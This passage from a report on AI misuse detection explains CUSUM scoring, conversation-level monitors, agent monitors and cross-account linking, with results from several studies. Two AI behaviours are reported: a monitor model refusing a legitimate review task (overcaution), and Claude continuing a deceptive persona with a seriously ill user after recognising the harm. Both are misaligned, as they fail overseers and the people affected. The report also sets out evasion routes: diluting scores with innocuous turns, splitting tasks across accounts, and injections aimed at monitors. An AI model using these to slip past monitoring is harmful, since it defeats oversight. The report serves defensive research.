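For 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the limits are 4.38 and −1.60. The weak signal from the section on single-input detectors has a likelihood ratio of 2 when it appears and 0.75 when it doesn't, so each appearance adds 0.69 to the total and each absence subtracts 0.29. Seven appearances in a row are enough to reach the upper limit. But a typical harmful user shows the signal in only 40% of messages, so the total rises by about 0.10 per message on average, and the test takes about 30 messages on average to reach a verdict. If the messages are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average.

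Wald's test assumes that a conversation is harmful or harmless from beginning to end. Many attacks open with ordinary questions, which would push the total to the lower limit and end the test before the attack began. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, deals with changes that can happen at any time. E. S. Page published it in 1954. It has no lower limit, and it never lets the total fall below zero:

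total = max(0, previous total + evidence from this turn − baseline)

In one version for conversations, the evidence is the log odds of the turn's score, and the baseline is the average log odds of harmless turns. Suppose harmless turns score 0.10, which gives a baseline of ln(0.10 ÷ 0.90), or −2.20. A turn that scores 0.30 has log odds of −0.85, so it adds 1.35. If the system raises an alarm at a total of 5, a conversation could go like this:

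| Turn | Score | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0.10 each | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 22 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 2.70 |
| 23 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 4.05 |
| 24 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 5.40, alarm |

The alarm comes on the fourth suspicious turn, with or without the long opening. Under Corll's rule, the opening would have cut the match ratio from 1 to 1/6.

A user can still dilute the evidence by adding turns that look more innocent than average. A turn that scores 0.03 subtracts 1.28 from the total. If the user alternates such turns with turns that score 0.30, each pair adds only 0.07, and it takes more than fifty pairs to trigger the alarm.

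The choice of baseline matters as much as the alarm level. If the baseline equals the harmless average, the total does not tend to fall in a harmless conversation, and random variation will eventually cause an alarm. If the log odds of harmless turns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a standard approximation puts the first false alarm at about 40 turns on average. Raising the baseline halfway to the level of the turns at 0.30 increases this to about 4,500 turns, but the alarm in the example then takes eight suspicious turns instead of four.

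Some systems give old evidence less weight over time, so that one odd remark doesn't count against a user throughout a long conversation. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes the score in *THRD* (2026), a defence for AI assistants, as a composite that decays over time. Fast decay can bring back the limit of the weighted average. If the total in the example shrinks by 30% before each turn, turns at 0.30 can never raise it above 4.5, which is too low to trigger the alarm. If it shrinks by 20%, the alarm comes on the seventh turn.

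George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM minimises the worst-case average delay in detecting a change. His proof requires independent observations and exact likelihood ratios. The guarantee doesn't apply to a conversation, because each turn depends on the last and a classifier's log odds are estimates. An operator therefore has to measure the delay and the false alarms on its own data.

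### CUSUM in SafeDream

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, used CUSUM to predict when an AI model was about to give in to an attack. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, processes the conversation up to the user's latest message, and the system records its internal activity in a layer associated with refusals.
2. Small networks compress that activity into 69 numbers and then into a risk score from 0 to 1.
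3. CUSUM adds the score's log odds to the running total, as in the example above.
4. If the total is close to the alarm level, another small network simulates eight attacking and eight harmless continuations, each three turns long. A large gap between the two groups triggers an early alarm.

The researchers measured how many turns before the model's first harmful reply the system raised the alarm. Three other classifiers identified that reply by majority vote. The researchers also compared the system with eight methods that don't keep a running total. The best of these, TARS, retrains the model to resist attacks.

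| Test set | SafeDream: turns of warning | SafeDream: false positive rate | TARS: turns of warning | TARS: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 | 7.9% | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 | 6.6% | 0.55 | 5.7% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 | 8.0% | 0.31 | 4.2% |

The five guard models in the comparison judged each turn separately and, on average, raised alarms after the harmful reply. SafeDream warned earliest on all three sets, but TARS had fewer false alarms on each. Some alarms may also have come too late, since the average warning came about one turn ahead.

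SafeDream reached an AUROC of 0.915 on SafeMTData, one of the two collections on which Corll's rule caught nothing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attacks in innocuous language are therefore detectable if the turn scores are based on more than word patterns. In SafeDream, each turn's score reflects the whole conversation up to that point.

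It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from CUSUM, because none of the eight rival methods both read the model's activity and kept a running total. When Yan and colleagues removed parts of their system, they found that the simulated futures did the most to raise alarms earlier, while CUSUM did the most to prevent false alarms. Even so, a false positive rate of 8% means flagging 800 of every 10,000 harmless conversations. The tests also covered only one model, with 7 billion parameters. Outside customers of a closed AI service couldn't read its model's internal activity.

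### Three signals of accumulating risk

Mishra and colleagues, who supplied the formal definition of accumulated risk in the first section, track three changes over a conversation instead of one score per turn:

- Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose. The system converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the lists.
- Information accumulation measures how much the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive details count for more, and the signal rises steeply as a profile nears completion.
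- The compliance gradient measures whether the model has been refusing less often over the last few turns.

The information signal is the most original of the three. If a complete profile of a woman consists of six equally sensitive details, such as her employer, location and schedule, the signal is the cube of the share disclosed. It is 0.04 after two details, 0.58 after five and 1 after all six. The steep rise matches how facts that are harmless separately come to identify someone together.

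The compliance gradient is the crudest, because the standard version detects refusals by keyword. In a check on 200 excerpts, it agreed with Meta's Llama Guard 3 only 11.5% of the time.

The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for information and 0.20 for compliance. The weights add up to 1, so this is another weighted average and can't exceed the highest of the three signals.

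### Length as a shortcut in CoSafe

On CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.9999, but counting user turns alone gives an AUROC of exactly 1. This is because all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 other conversations have one.

Mishra and colleagues then compared the same 750 attacks with 132 harmless conversations that also had three user turns. The AUROC of the weighted sum fell to 0.083, so it nearly always ranked a harmless conversation as riskier than an attack. The drift signal responds to any change of subject, and people in ordinary conversations change the subject more than attackers do.

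Many of the one-turn conversations in CoSafe are also direct attacks, not harmless requests. This probably explains why GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of only 0.66 on the collection when asked to judge the full text, since correctly rating those attacks as harmful would have lowered its score.

It is easy to overlook conversation length when testing a rule that accumulates evidence. In a longer conversation, the running total has more chances to reach the alarm level, and the highest turn score is likely to be higher. If the attacks in a test are longer than the harmless conversations, even a useless detector can appear to work. Matching the attacks with harmless conversations of equal length removes that advantage.

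Mishra and colleagues built such a test, CRA-Bench. Its first version has 1,200 synthetic conversations of eight user turns each. Half are attacks of three kinds, and half are harmless counterparts on the same topics. On this test, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.598. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations.

That overall figure averages very different results. The weighted sum was nearly perfect on forbidden tasks split into questions (AUROC 0.985) and perfect on gradual pressure (AUROC 1). On questions that gradually exposed a person's private details, its AUROC was 0.159, meaning it usually scored the harmless conversations as riskier. Those conversations asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the information signal counted the many names and places in the answers as disclosures. The attacks asked about invented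 people, about whom there was less to say. Even carefully matched conversations can therefore differ in ways that reverse a signal.

### A trained model and two guards

CRA-Net, the framework's trained model, is a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters. At each turn, it uses the three signals and five other features, such as the length of the reply and the number of newly mentioned entities, to update an internal summary of the conversation and return a probability of harm. Unlike the weighted sum, it can learn that a rise in one signal matters more when another is rising too.

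The researchers tested it on the original CRA-Bench and on a version in which a language model had paraphrased the templates. They also trained a variant to hide which kind of attack it was processing, in the hope that it would rely on more general features. The last test used human-written conversations, with the 750 attacks from CoSafe and 222 harmless chats, all with three user turns. The figures below are AUROCs:

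| Detector | Original CRA-Bench | Paraphrased CRA-Bench | Human-written conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net variant | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | not tested | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | not tested | 0.992 | 0.997 |

For the two guards, the middle column refers to a larger paraphrased version with five kinds of attack.

CRA-Net's drop from 0.993 to 0.829 shows that part of its first result came from memorised templates. It also often fails on kinds of attack that were not in its training data. After training on four kinds, it had an average AUROC of 0.628 on the fifth, and on split-up tasks it gave harmless conversations higher risk scores than attacks more often than not.

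Both guards were close to perfect on synthetic attacks, but on human-written ones Llama Guard fell well below CRA-Net while Qwen3Guard stayed at the top. An operator choosing between them on synthetic data would not have seen this difference. However, the human-written test takes its attacks and its harmless chats from different collections, so a detector could score well by picking up differences in style or topic. The paper also reports that both guards flag every harmless chat at 90% recall. That can't be right for Qwen3Guard, because its AUROC would then be at most 0.90, which is lower than the paper reports.

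A detector that ranks conversations well still needs a usable threshold. With the threshold set on synthetic conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, at a false positive rate of 1.8%. Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on ordinary conversations instead. With a threshold of 0.492, the variant flagged none of 1,000 real chats and, by their account, caught every attack in the benchmark. But it had flagged every real chat at 0.476, so a shift of less than 0.02 in its scores could make it flag every ordinary conversation.

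### Monitors that read the accumulated history

Adding up turn scores fails when turns are harmful only in combination, as the photographs and captions were. A language model that reads the turns together can take the combination into account.

The monitor published with DecomposedHarm, a 2025 collection of harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps, assesses all the steps so far as a whole each time a new one arrives. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a separate moderator, trained on human-labelled conversations, that warns the main model of hidden intent. The moderator reportedly cut the success rate of attacks by 51.2% without much loss of capability. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) applies the idea to image generation, where a user can build a hateful story from pictures that are each acceptable. A monitor that followed the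 whole interaction had high recall and very few false alarms.

A service can also have the assistant itself assess risk across the conversation. One prompt in *TRACE* (2026) instructs the model to review the full conversation before each reply, consider what the user is ultimately trying to achieve, and check whether a request it refused earlier has come back in a new form. It also includes an instruction not to refuse just because a topic is sensitive. This method is easy to set up, but it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to persuade.

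How late a monitor acts depends on when it checks the model's reply. THRD checks the reply only after the user has received it, and uses the result on the next turn. *THRD* defends this by arguing that a single partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation. But suppose a user needs three answers, each harmless alone, to complete a forbidden procedure. After the third, the user has no reason to send a fourth message, which is when THRD would use its check of that answer.

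Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, designed a monitor called TurnGate that checks the conversation so far together with the model's proposed reply. It looks for the earliest turn at which delivering that reply would make the whole exchange enough to enable a harmful action. In the example, it should let the first two answers through and withhold the third. More harmless questions are answered this way than with a monitor that blocks at the first sign of trouble, but every reply has to wait for the check.

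TurnGate's training data reflect the same aim and, according to *One Turn Too Late*, include attacks that branch in several directions, matched harmless cases that are hard to tell from attacks, and labels for the earliest turn that enables harm. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detects harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors, refuses few harmless requests, and works on subjects and attack methods it wasn't trained on. The labels may be the hardest part to reproduce, since two experts could reasonably disagree about which answer made a procedure complete.

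### When the history gets too long

A monitor that reads everything may not use all of it. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models as monitors of an AI agent that made payments for a user. They wrote synthetic records in matched pairs, one with a violation and one without, and padded them with irrelevant activity. The monitors rated how suspicious each record was on a scale from 1 to 5.

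In short records, monitors usually rated violations as more suspicious than harmless records. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the average difference shrank to about zero in records of more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated the harmless records as more suspicious. The difference shrank especially sharply when the evidence was scattered across the record, which is the case that matters most for compound risk.

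Yang and colleagues got better results by dividing the work between two models. One lists the relevant facts in a ledger without judging them, and the other assesses only the ledger. For most types of violation, the difference in ratings rose above 1.5, even in the longest records. The method also avoided a failure in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused to assess suspicious payments, apparently because it misclassified the task as a request for help with money laundering.

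The comparison somewhat favours the ledger, because its instructions named the kind of facts to extract for each type of violation, while the ordinary monitor was only told in general terms to look for concerning behaviour. Part of the gain may come from knowing what to look for, which an operator won't always know. The neutral wording also sometimes kept the judge from seeing how serious a pattern was. Few ordinary chats reach 50,000 tokens, but the records of AI agents often do. Newer models may cope better than the ones in this study.

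### Choosing between a formula and a model

The methods differ widely in speed, though the times below come from different machines and allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | What it examines | Time | A measured weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak plus accumulation | Word patterns | Microseconds per request | 0% recall on two sets of attacks in innocuous language |
| SafeDream | The model's internal activity | Under 100 ms extra when it simulates futures | False positive rate of 6.6% to 8.0% |
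| CRA-Net | Three signals and five other features | 73 ms per turn after 8 turns, 1.7 s after 128 | Often fails on new kinds of attack |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | The full text | 84 ms for 8 turns | AUROC of 0.695 on human-written conversations |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | The full text | 1 to 3 s | AUROC of 0.66 on CoSafe, whose labels are unsuitable |

CRA-Net is slower than it appears. The network itself takes 0.2 ms for an eight-turn conversation, but calculating the signals takes 73 ms per turn, about as long as Llama Guard takes to read the whole text. This calculation also gets slower as the conversation grows, because the test software recalculates the signals from the beginning each time. However, CRA-Net offers an explanation in terms of three named signals, which a reviewer can check.

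A model that rereads the history at every turn has a similar problem. In a conversation of 20 turns with 200 tokens each, reading every turn once takes 4,000 tokens, while rereading the full history each time takes 42,000. At the price Mishra and colleagues give for GPT-4o-mini's input, $0.15 per million tokens, the difference is $5,700 per million conversations. Shortening conversations before a guard model reads them can reduce this cost. Corll cites a system that does this, which used 94.6% fewer tokens and still had a recall of 93.8%.

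Formulas have other advantages over models. They give the same answer every time, and an auditor can recalculate any decision by hand. A language model reads text written by the person it is supposed to judge, and that text may contain instructions aimed at the monitor. A formula can't be manipulated this way, but it depends entirely on the scores it receives. For example, a user who avoids the listed patterns gets a score of zero from Corll's rule.

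For harm that leaves weak traces in many turns, CUSUM with well-calibrated scores is a sensible first choice, because it adds up the evidence and ignores a long harmless opening. If the harm is assembled from harmless parts, only a monitor that reads the parts together could detect it. A service can combine the two by running CUSUM, which takes little compute, on every conversation and having a language model read those whose total rises. This would miss attacks that never raise the total, so the service should also send the model a random sample of low-scoring conversations. Both monitors lose the earlier evidence when the user moves to a new conversation or account, unless the service can link the histories.

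## How can evidence be joined across sessions, accounts and users?

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that people were using its models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, just as honest applicants do. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that a service has to consider many separate requests together to recognise such a scheme.

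The service has to decide which requests belong together and then judge the group. These steps fail separately. It may put all of an applicant's requests in one file and still find nothing but job-hunting advice. Or it may have an excellent judge but keep the requests in ten files, each too small to look odd. If schemes that the service fails to join always escape, then

share caught = share joined × share of joined schemes that the judge recognises

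If a service joins the evidence for 60% of schemes and recognises 90% of those, it catches 54% of all schemes. Recognising every joined scheme would raise this only to 60%, while joining the evidence for 90% of schemes at the same recognition rate would raise it to 81%.

### What connects one request to another

| Grouped by | What the service compares | One actor looks like several if | Several people look like one if |
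|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Logins, or the keys that identify customers' software | The actor opens more accounts | A family, company or reseller shares an account |
| Device or payment | Device identifiers, cards, network addresses | The actor has several devices or cards | Colleagues share a network or a company card |
| Timing | When accounts register, log in or act | The actor spreads the work over weeks | A news event brings many people at once |
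| Content | Wording, links or apparent purpose | The parts of the task have different subjects | A class gets the same assignment |

Each of these signals has a likelihood ratio, so a service can combine them the way it combines the scores for one item. Suppose two accounts picked at random have a one in a million chance of having the same owner, and that 30% of pairs with the same owner share a payment card, compared with one in 10 million other pairs. A shared card has a likelihood ratio of 3 million and raises the probability of a common owner to 75%. If the accounts are also active at the same hours, with a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability rises to 97%, provided the two signals are independent. The matching hours alone would raise it only to about one in 100,000.

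Even very accurate rules make mistakes when there are many pairs to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a rule that wrongly joins one pair in a billion still creates 500 false links. The errors grow when links are chained together. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a café's network with C, a simple rule puts A and C in one group although they have nothing in common. Requiring each member to have links to several others prevents many such chains but also excludes some real members. Security teams that add up alerts on linked accounts and machines have the same problem (see the section on false alarms).

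### One actor split, strangers merged

In the earlier example of ten weak signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability of harm rose from 0.1% to 51%. If the same person sends the ten messages from five accounts, two from each, the probability calculated for each account is only 0.4%. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and combine signals from different people. Ten colleagues on one office network might each send one message that happens to contain a signal. A system that treats the network as one person would calculate the same 51%, even though no one person sent all ten messages.

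Both errors appear in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a campaign to train rival models on the reasoning of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic attributes the campaign to Alibaba and counted nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool. After Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic moved to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to the report, so they were serving more than one organisation.

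In another case, a single account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account turned out to be a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anyone who treated the account as one person would have read that application alongside the other customers' requests.

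When an attacker uses stolen credentials, their activity appears under the victim's account. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month using only keys stolen from other customers, so his traffic was mixed with theirs. Banning a key's owner would punish the victim. Account history could still help, because a sudden change in what a customer asks for is a warning sign, but the service would need to split the history at the point of the theft.

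### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, tested what a service gains by keeping a history for each user. Their study first appeared as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. It needed questions that safeguards should block and that a weak AI model couldn't answer without help, so the researchers built a collection called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, or BSD:

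1. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, into more harmful ones.
2. The researchers kept the questions on which several strong models, all willing to respond, agreed about the answer. This left 4,042.
3. They kept those that safety-trained versions of Claude refused, which left 1,227.
4. They kept those that two weaker models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

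The researchers kept 50 biology questions and made another 15 about cybersecurity. The paper's main text gives a figure of 4,800 initial candidates, but the three rounds in an appendix add up to 7,500. The researchers used agreement between models instead of an expert's judgement to decide the correct answers, so some of the answers could be wrong.

The attacked models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5, released in August 2025. When asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions because it refused most of them. A small model that used GPT-5's replies to innocent-looking parts of the questions got 45% right. Guessing would get about 25% right if each question has four options.

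A stronger assistant benefited less from the help. Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, got 73% right alone, with no improvement when GPT-5 helped and a gain of 12 percentage points when Gemini 2.5 did. The 73% may be inflated, because the correct answers were defined by agreement among a group of models that included a Qwen3 model. Still, joining histories on one service prevents less harm if people can do the same work with a model they run themselves.

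Brown and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from 2024, could distinguish prompts derived from BSD questions from prompts derived from the original WMDP questions, which the safety-trained models answer freely. Its AUROC was 0.60 for single parts, only slightly better than guessing, and 0.71 for jailbreaks, which try to get a model to answer the whole question. Training the guard on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The labels limit how well any detector could do on this test, because a part counts as harmful based on the question it came from, even if an honest student would ask exactly the same thing.

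### A file of each user's most suspicious requests

The per-user defence keeps a file of the prompts with the highest harm scores from all of a user's sessions. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads it together with the file and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the service denies further requests. The researchers assumed that the model could read about 30 prompts at once, so the file has to be short. Keeping the most recent prompts would be simpler, but ordinary activity would soon push out the important ones.

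With the file, the AUROC of the trained Llama Guard rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while that of Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The history was therefore worth much more to the model that could reason about it. Whether 0.86 is good enough depends on how rare harmful prompts are. The study reports precision at 90% recall:

| Share of harmful prompts | Each prompt alone | File for each user |
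|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Under 0.1% | 17.4% |

Brown and colleagues conclude that the file does dramatically better, but much of the gap comes from the base rates. Precision in the middle column is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, which has to fall as harmful prompts become rarer. Precision in the right-hand column is the share of flagged users who are harmful, and the number of harmful users doesn't change when each of them sends more innocent prompts. A precision of 17% is an improvement only if clearly fewer than 17% of the users in the test were harmful. The paper's column of false positive rates can't show whether they were, because it contains only 1 minus the precision. Whatever the base rate, more than four in five flagged users were harmless, so an automatic ban would be hard to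 defend.

The file is also biased against busy accounts. If 1% of harmless prompts look suspicious, someone who has sent 200 harmless prompts would have about two that do. A company account that has sent 20,000 would have about 200, more than enough to fill all 30 places. The monitor would then read only suspicious-looking prompts, even if each came from a different employee. Comparing each account with others of similar size would reduce this bias.

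Brown and colleagues assume that each user keeps one account, and they did not test any defence that clusters requests from different accounts. They argue that new accounts cost money and take effort to create, that services could demand stronger proof of identity, and that moving between accounts may itself leave traces. This is a reasonable argument for making accounts harder to obtain, but the experiment didn't measure how much that would help.

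### Searching by purpose: TwinGate

TwinGate, a defence for AI services, searches all traffic for earlier requests with a similar purpose, whoever sent them, so opening another account doesn't hide a user's earlier requests. Such a search usually turns each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for stored requests with similar lists. Several close matches that together resemble a known kind of harmful task would count against the new request.

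Matching inputs by subject would not be enough. A nurse, a crime novelist and a poisoner may all ask about the same drug, while the parts of a single harmful plan may concern a drug, a delivery firm and a person's daily routine. The model that produces the embeddings has to learn to place the parts of a plan close together and keep the nurse's question away from them. Training it requires many examples of harmful tasks broken into parts, and the model may work poorly on kinds of task the examples don't cover.

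False matches also increase with the number of stored requests. If a service stores 300 million requests and the search wrongly matches one in a million unrelated requests, each new request will have about 300 false matches. The search must be far more selective, or use accounts and timing to narrow the candidates.

Even a perfect search finds only requests that would fit one plan, which is weaker evidence than finding that the accounts behind them share an owner. If the requests came from strangers, the last person to ask would be refused an answer because of what the others had asked. Sun and colleagues' proof in the first section means that no search over the same records can fully prevent this.

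### Clustering conversations: Clio

Anthropic built Clio for people who want to know how customers use Claude without reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and summarises features such as the task, leaving out private details.
2. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and groups the similar ones.
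3. A language model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. The system drops groups that contain too few people or conversations.
4. A further check looks for private information that got through, and analysts browse the remaining groups.

Analysts see descriptions and totals, such as a group of people asking for help with cover letters. Anthropic once found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across the accounts did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

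Clio finds patterns after the event, while a search like TwinGate's can act on a request as it arrives. Clio's privacy rule drops small groups, which hides a lone actor with a dozen conversations. The rule is better suited to detecting spam networks, which are large. To ban the accounts in a group, an investigator has to trace the group's description back to those accounts, and their owners lose the privacy protection at that point. Brown and colleagues add that Clio's developers published no quantitative evaluation of it as a defence, so its recall on coordinated abuse is unknown.

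### Coordinated accounts on social platforms

Social platforms have been linking evidence across accounts for longer, and their task is easier in one respect. Making a page look popular requires sending many accounts to the same page, which leaves a pattern that the platform can look for.

SynchroTrap, a system tested at Facebook and Instagram, looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same things at about the same time. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a page or a network address, and fall within a set period. The system then measures how similar two accounts are:

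similarity = matching actions ÷ all different actions by either account

If two accounts each perform ten actions and eight of them match, they perform 12 different actions between them, so their similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. With one match, it is 1 ÷ 19, or 0.05. SynchroTrap links highly similar pairs and treats the linked accounts as a group. In one month it found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns. The method therefore works at the scale of a large platform, but its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many campaigns it missed.

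Requiring a sustained match helps avoid mistaking ordinary users for a coordinated group. Thousands of fans may share a band's announcement in the same minute, but they rarely go on to share the same ten links in the same ten minutes. In *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues (2020) used a similar test to look for Facebook pages and groups that repeatedly shared the same news links almost simultaneously around two Italian elections. Such a match proves only coordination. A party's local branches may openly share links on a schedule, so someone still has to judge whether the group is deceptive.

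Similar wording can connect accounts in the same way as a shared link, but paraphrasing weakens this method. Language models make paraphrasing easy, so accounts can now repeat one message in hundreds of different forms. Timing and shared links are harder to vary, because a campaign's posts still have to appear together and lead to the same place.

These methods transfer only partly to AI services. They should find a spam network that sends Claude the same prompt from 500 accounts, but they're likely to miss a person who asks five different questions from five accounts, because nothing is repeated.

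### Judging an account or a campaign as a whole

Investigators can use evidence that an automated monitor doesn't have. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes their work as detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, attributing it to someone where the evidence allows, and banning the accounts involved. Investigators often assess more than a single conversation. For example, Anthropic summarised each account's activity in a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

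The September 2026 report describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real, though about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people, who used up a paid allowance as they chatted. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. The scheme became clear from facts about the operation, such as the advertising, the workers recruited to take video calls so the apps would seem genuine, and developers' documents describing features that behaved differently during app store review.

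In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but kept replying in character. Each of these moments was a weak signal, but counting them across all the studio's accounts might have drawn attention to it sooner.

In the other case, readers would have seen about 70 separate news sites, 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 other accounts posting comments. Anthropic saw a single customer account producing articles for all the sites, at least 8,913 in about 20 languages. Someone had registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them together, which helped investigators trace the network to a French advertising agency. A search for shared opinions might have split the network in two, because the operation rewrote the same story to suit opposing political sides.

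The company reported both cases itself and chose them because they were notable successes. They are good evidence that some harm is recognisable only at this level, but they don't show how many similar operations went unnoticed or how many honest customers investigators examined and cleared.

### Raising the alarm at the right time

Joining the right inputs isn't much use if the alarm comes after the damage. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) proposes a test that accounts for when the alarm comes. It covers monitors of AI agents, which act through tools such as email, and tests them on decomposition attacks and on prompt injections hidden in what the agent reads.

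A monitor succeeds only if its first alarm falls inside the *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits itself to something harmful and closes when it carries out the action that achieves the attacker's goal. If an agent commits itself at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email and passes on the stolen data at message 68, an alarm at message 1 interrupts innocent work, and one at message 71 comes too late.

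The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic conversations, including harmless ones and ones in which the agent refuses. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. These are some of the results with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: AUROC | Split tasks: recall | Split tasks: alarm in window | Injections: AUROC | Injections: alarm in window |
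|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Whole conversation, for the intent of the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Quotations from the conversation, which a second step scores | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The monitor with the best recall on split tasks had the worst timing. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparation that harmed nobody. An early alarm could be useful if it leads to human review, but would disrupt legitimate work if it triggers a block. Accepting alarms up to four messages before the window raised the timing scores of the five monitors compared by 14 to 27 percentage points.

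Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the scores. Setting them beforehand lowered Gemma's timing scores on split tasks by about 12 points on average. The start of the window is also uncertain, since two AI raters picked the same message in only 27 of 40 conversations. The monitor that read one message at a time did well on split tasks, which suggests that many of them include an action that looks harmful by itself.

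The benchmark tests whether a monitor can assess evidence that is already grouped, but not whether it can find related evidence across several accounts. Each record is a single conversation, so the monitor starts with the correct grouping. A service that had to find the related evidence first would have less time left to assess it and would include some unrelated material.

### What it costs to keep and link histories

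User histories long enough to reveal a harmful plan also reveal a lot about users who have no such plan, because people ask AI services about illnesses, debts, divorces and trouble at work. Linking accounts adds information that no single account contains, for instance that an anonymous poster on a support forum is a particular firm's accountant. If the link is wrong, one person's history counts as evidence against another, and neither is likely to find out.

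An investigation may also expose data from people who are not the provider's customers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. While investigating the accounts involved, Anthropic found those customers' surveillance records, internal code and live passwords. If the report is accurate, they had not chosen to share any of this data with Anthropic.

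Retention limits reduce these risks but make detection harder. European data protection law, for example, requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose. Suppose someone sends one weak signal a week for ten weeks, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the service deletes everything after 30 days. The service never holds more than five of the ten signals, so the probability of harm peaks at 3% instead of 51%. A longer limit would let the service catch this person, but it would also have to keep everyone else's requests for longer.

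A service can delete the text and keep only a running score for each account. This intrudes little on privacy and would still count all ten signals. But it would miss harmful combinations of individually harmless questions, and a reviewer couldn't check whether the score was fair. If the service later discovers that it merged two people, it can't divide the score between them unless it also kept a record of what each signal added.

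Short passages of text can often be recovered from their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) reports recovering 92% of 32-token passages word for word. A service that stores embeddings to search for related requests should therefore protect them as carefully as the requests themselves.

Some business customers buy access on the condition that the provider retains no data, which a hospital or law firm may have a duty to require. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but it has no stored requests to join afterwards. Anthropic's report describes a platform that used such an arrangement to hide its content while serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Claude isn't available. In May 2026 a classifier blocked requests for help with a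 grant application on making a virus more transmissible. Investigators learned how the platform worked partly because its developers also used Claude through accounts outside the arrangement. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that retain no data.

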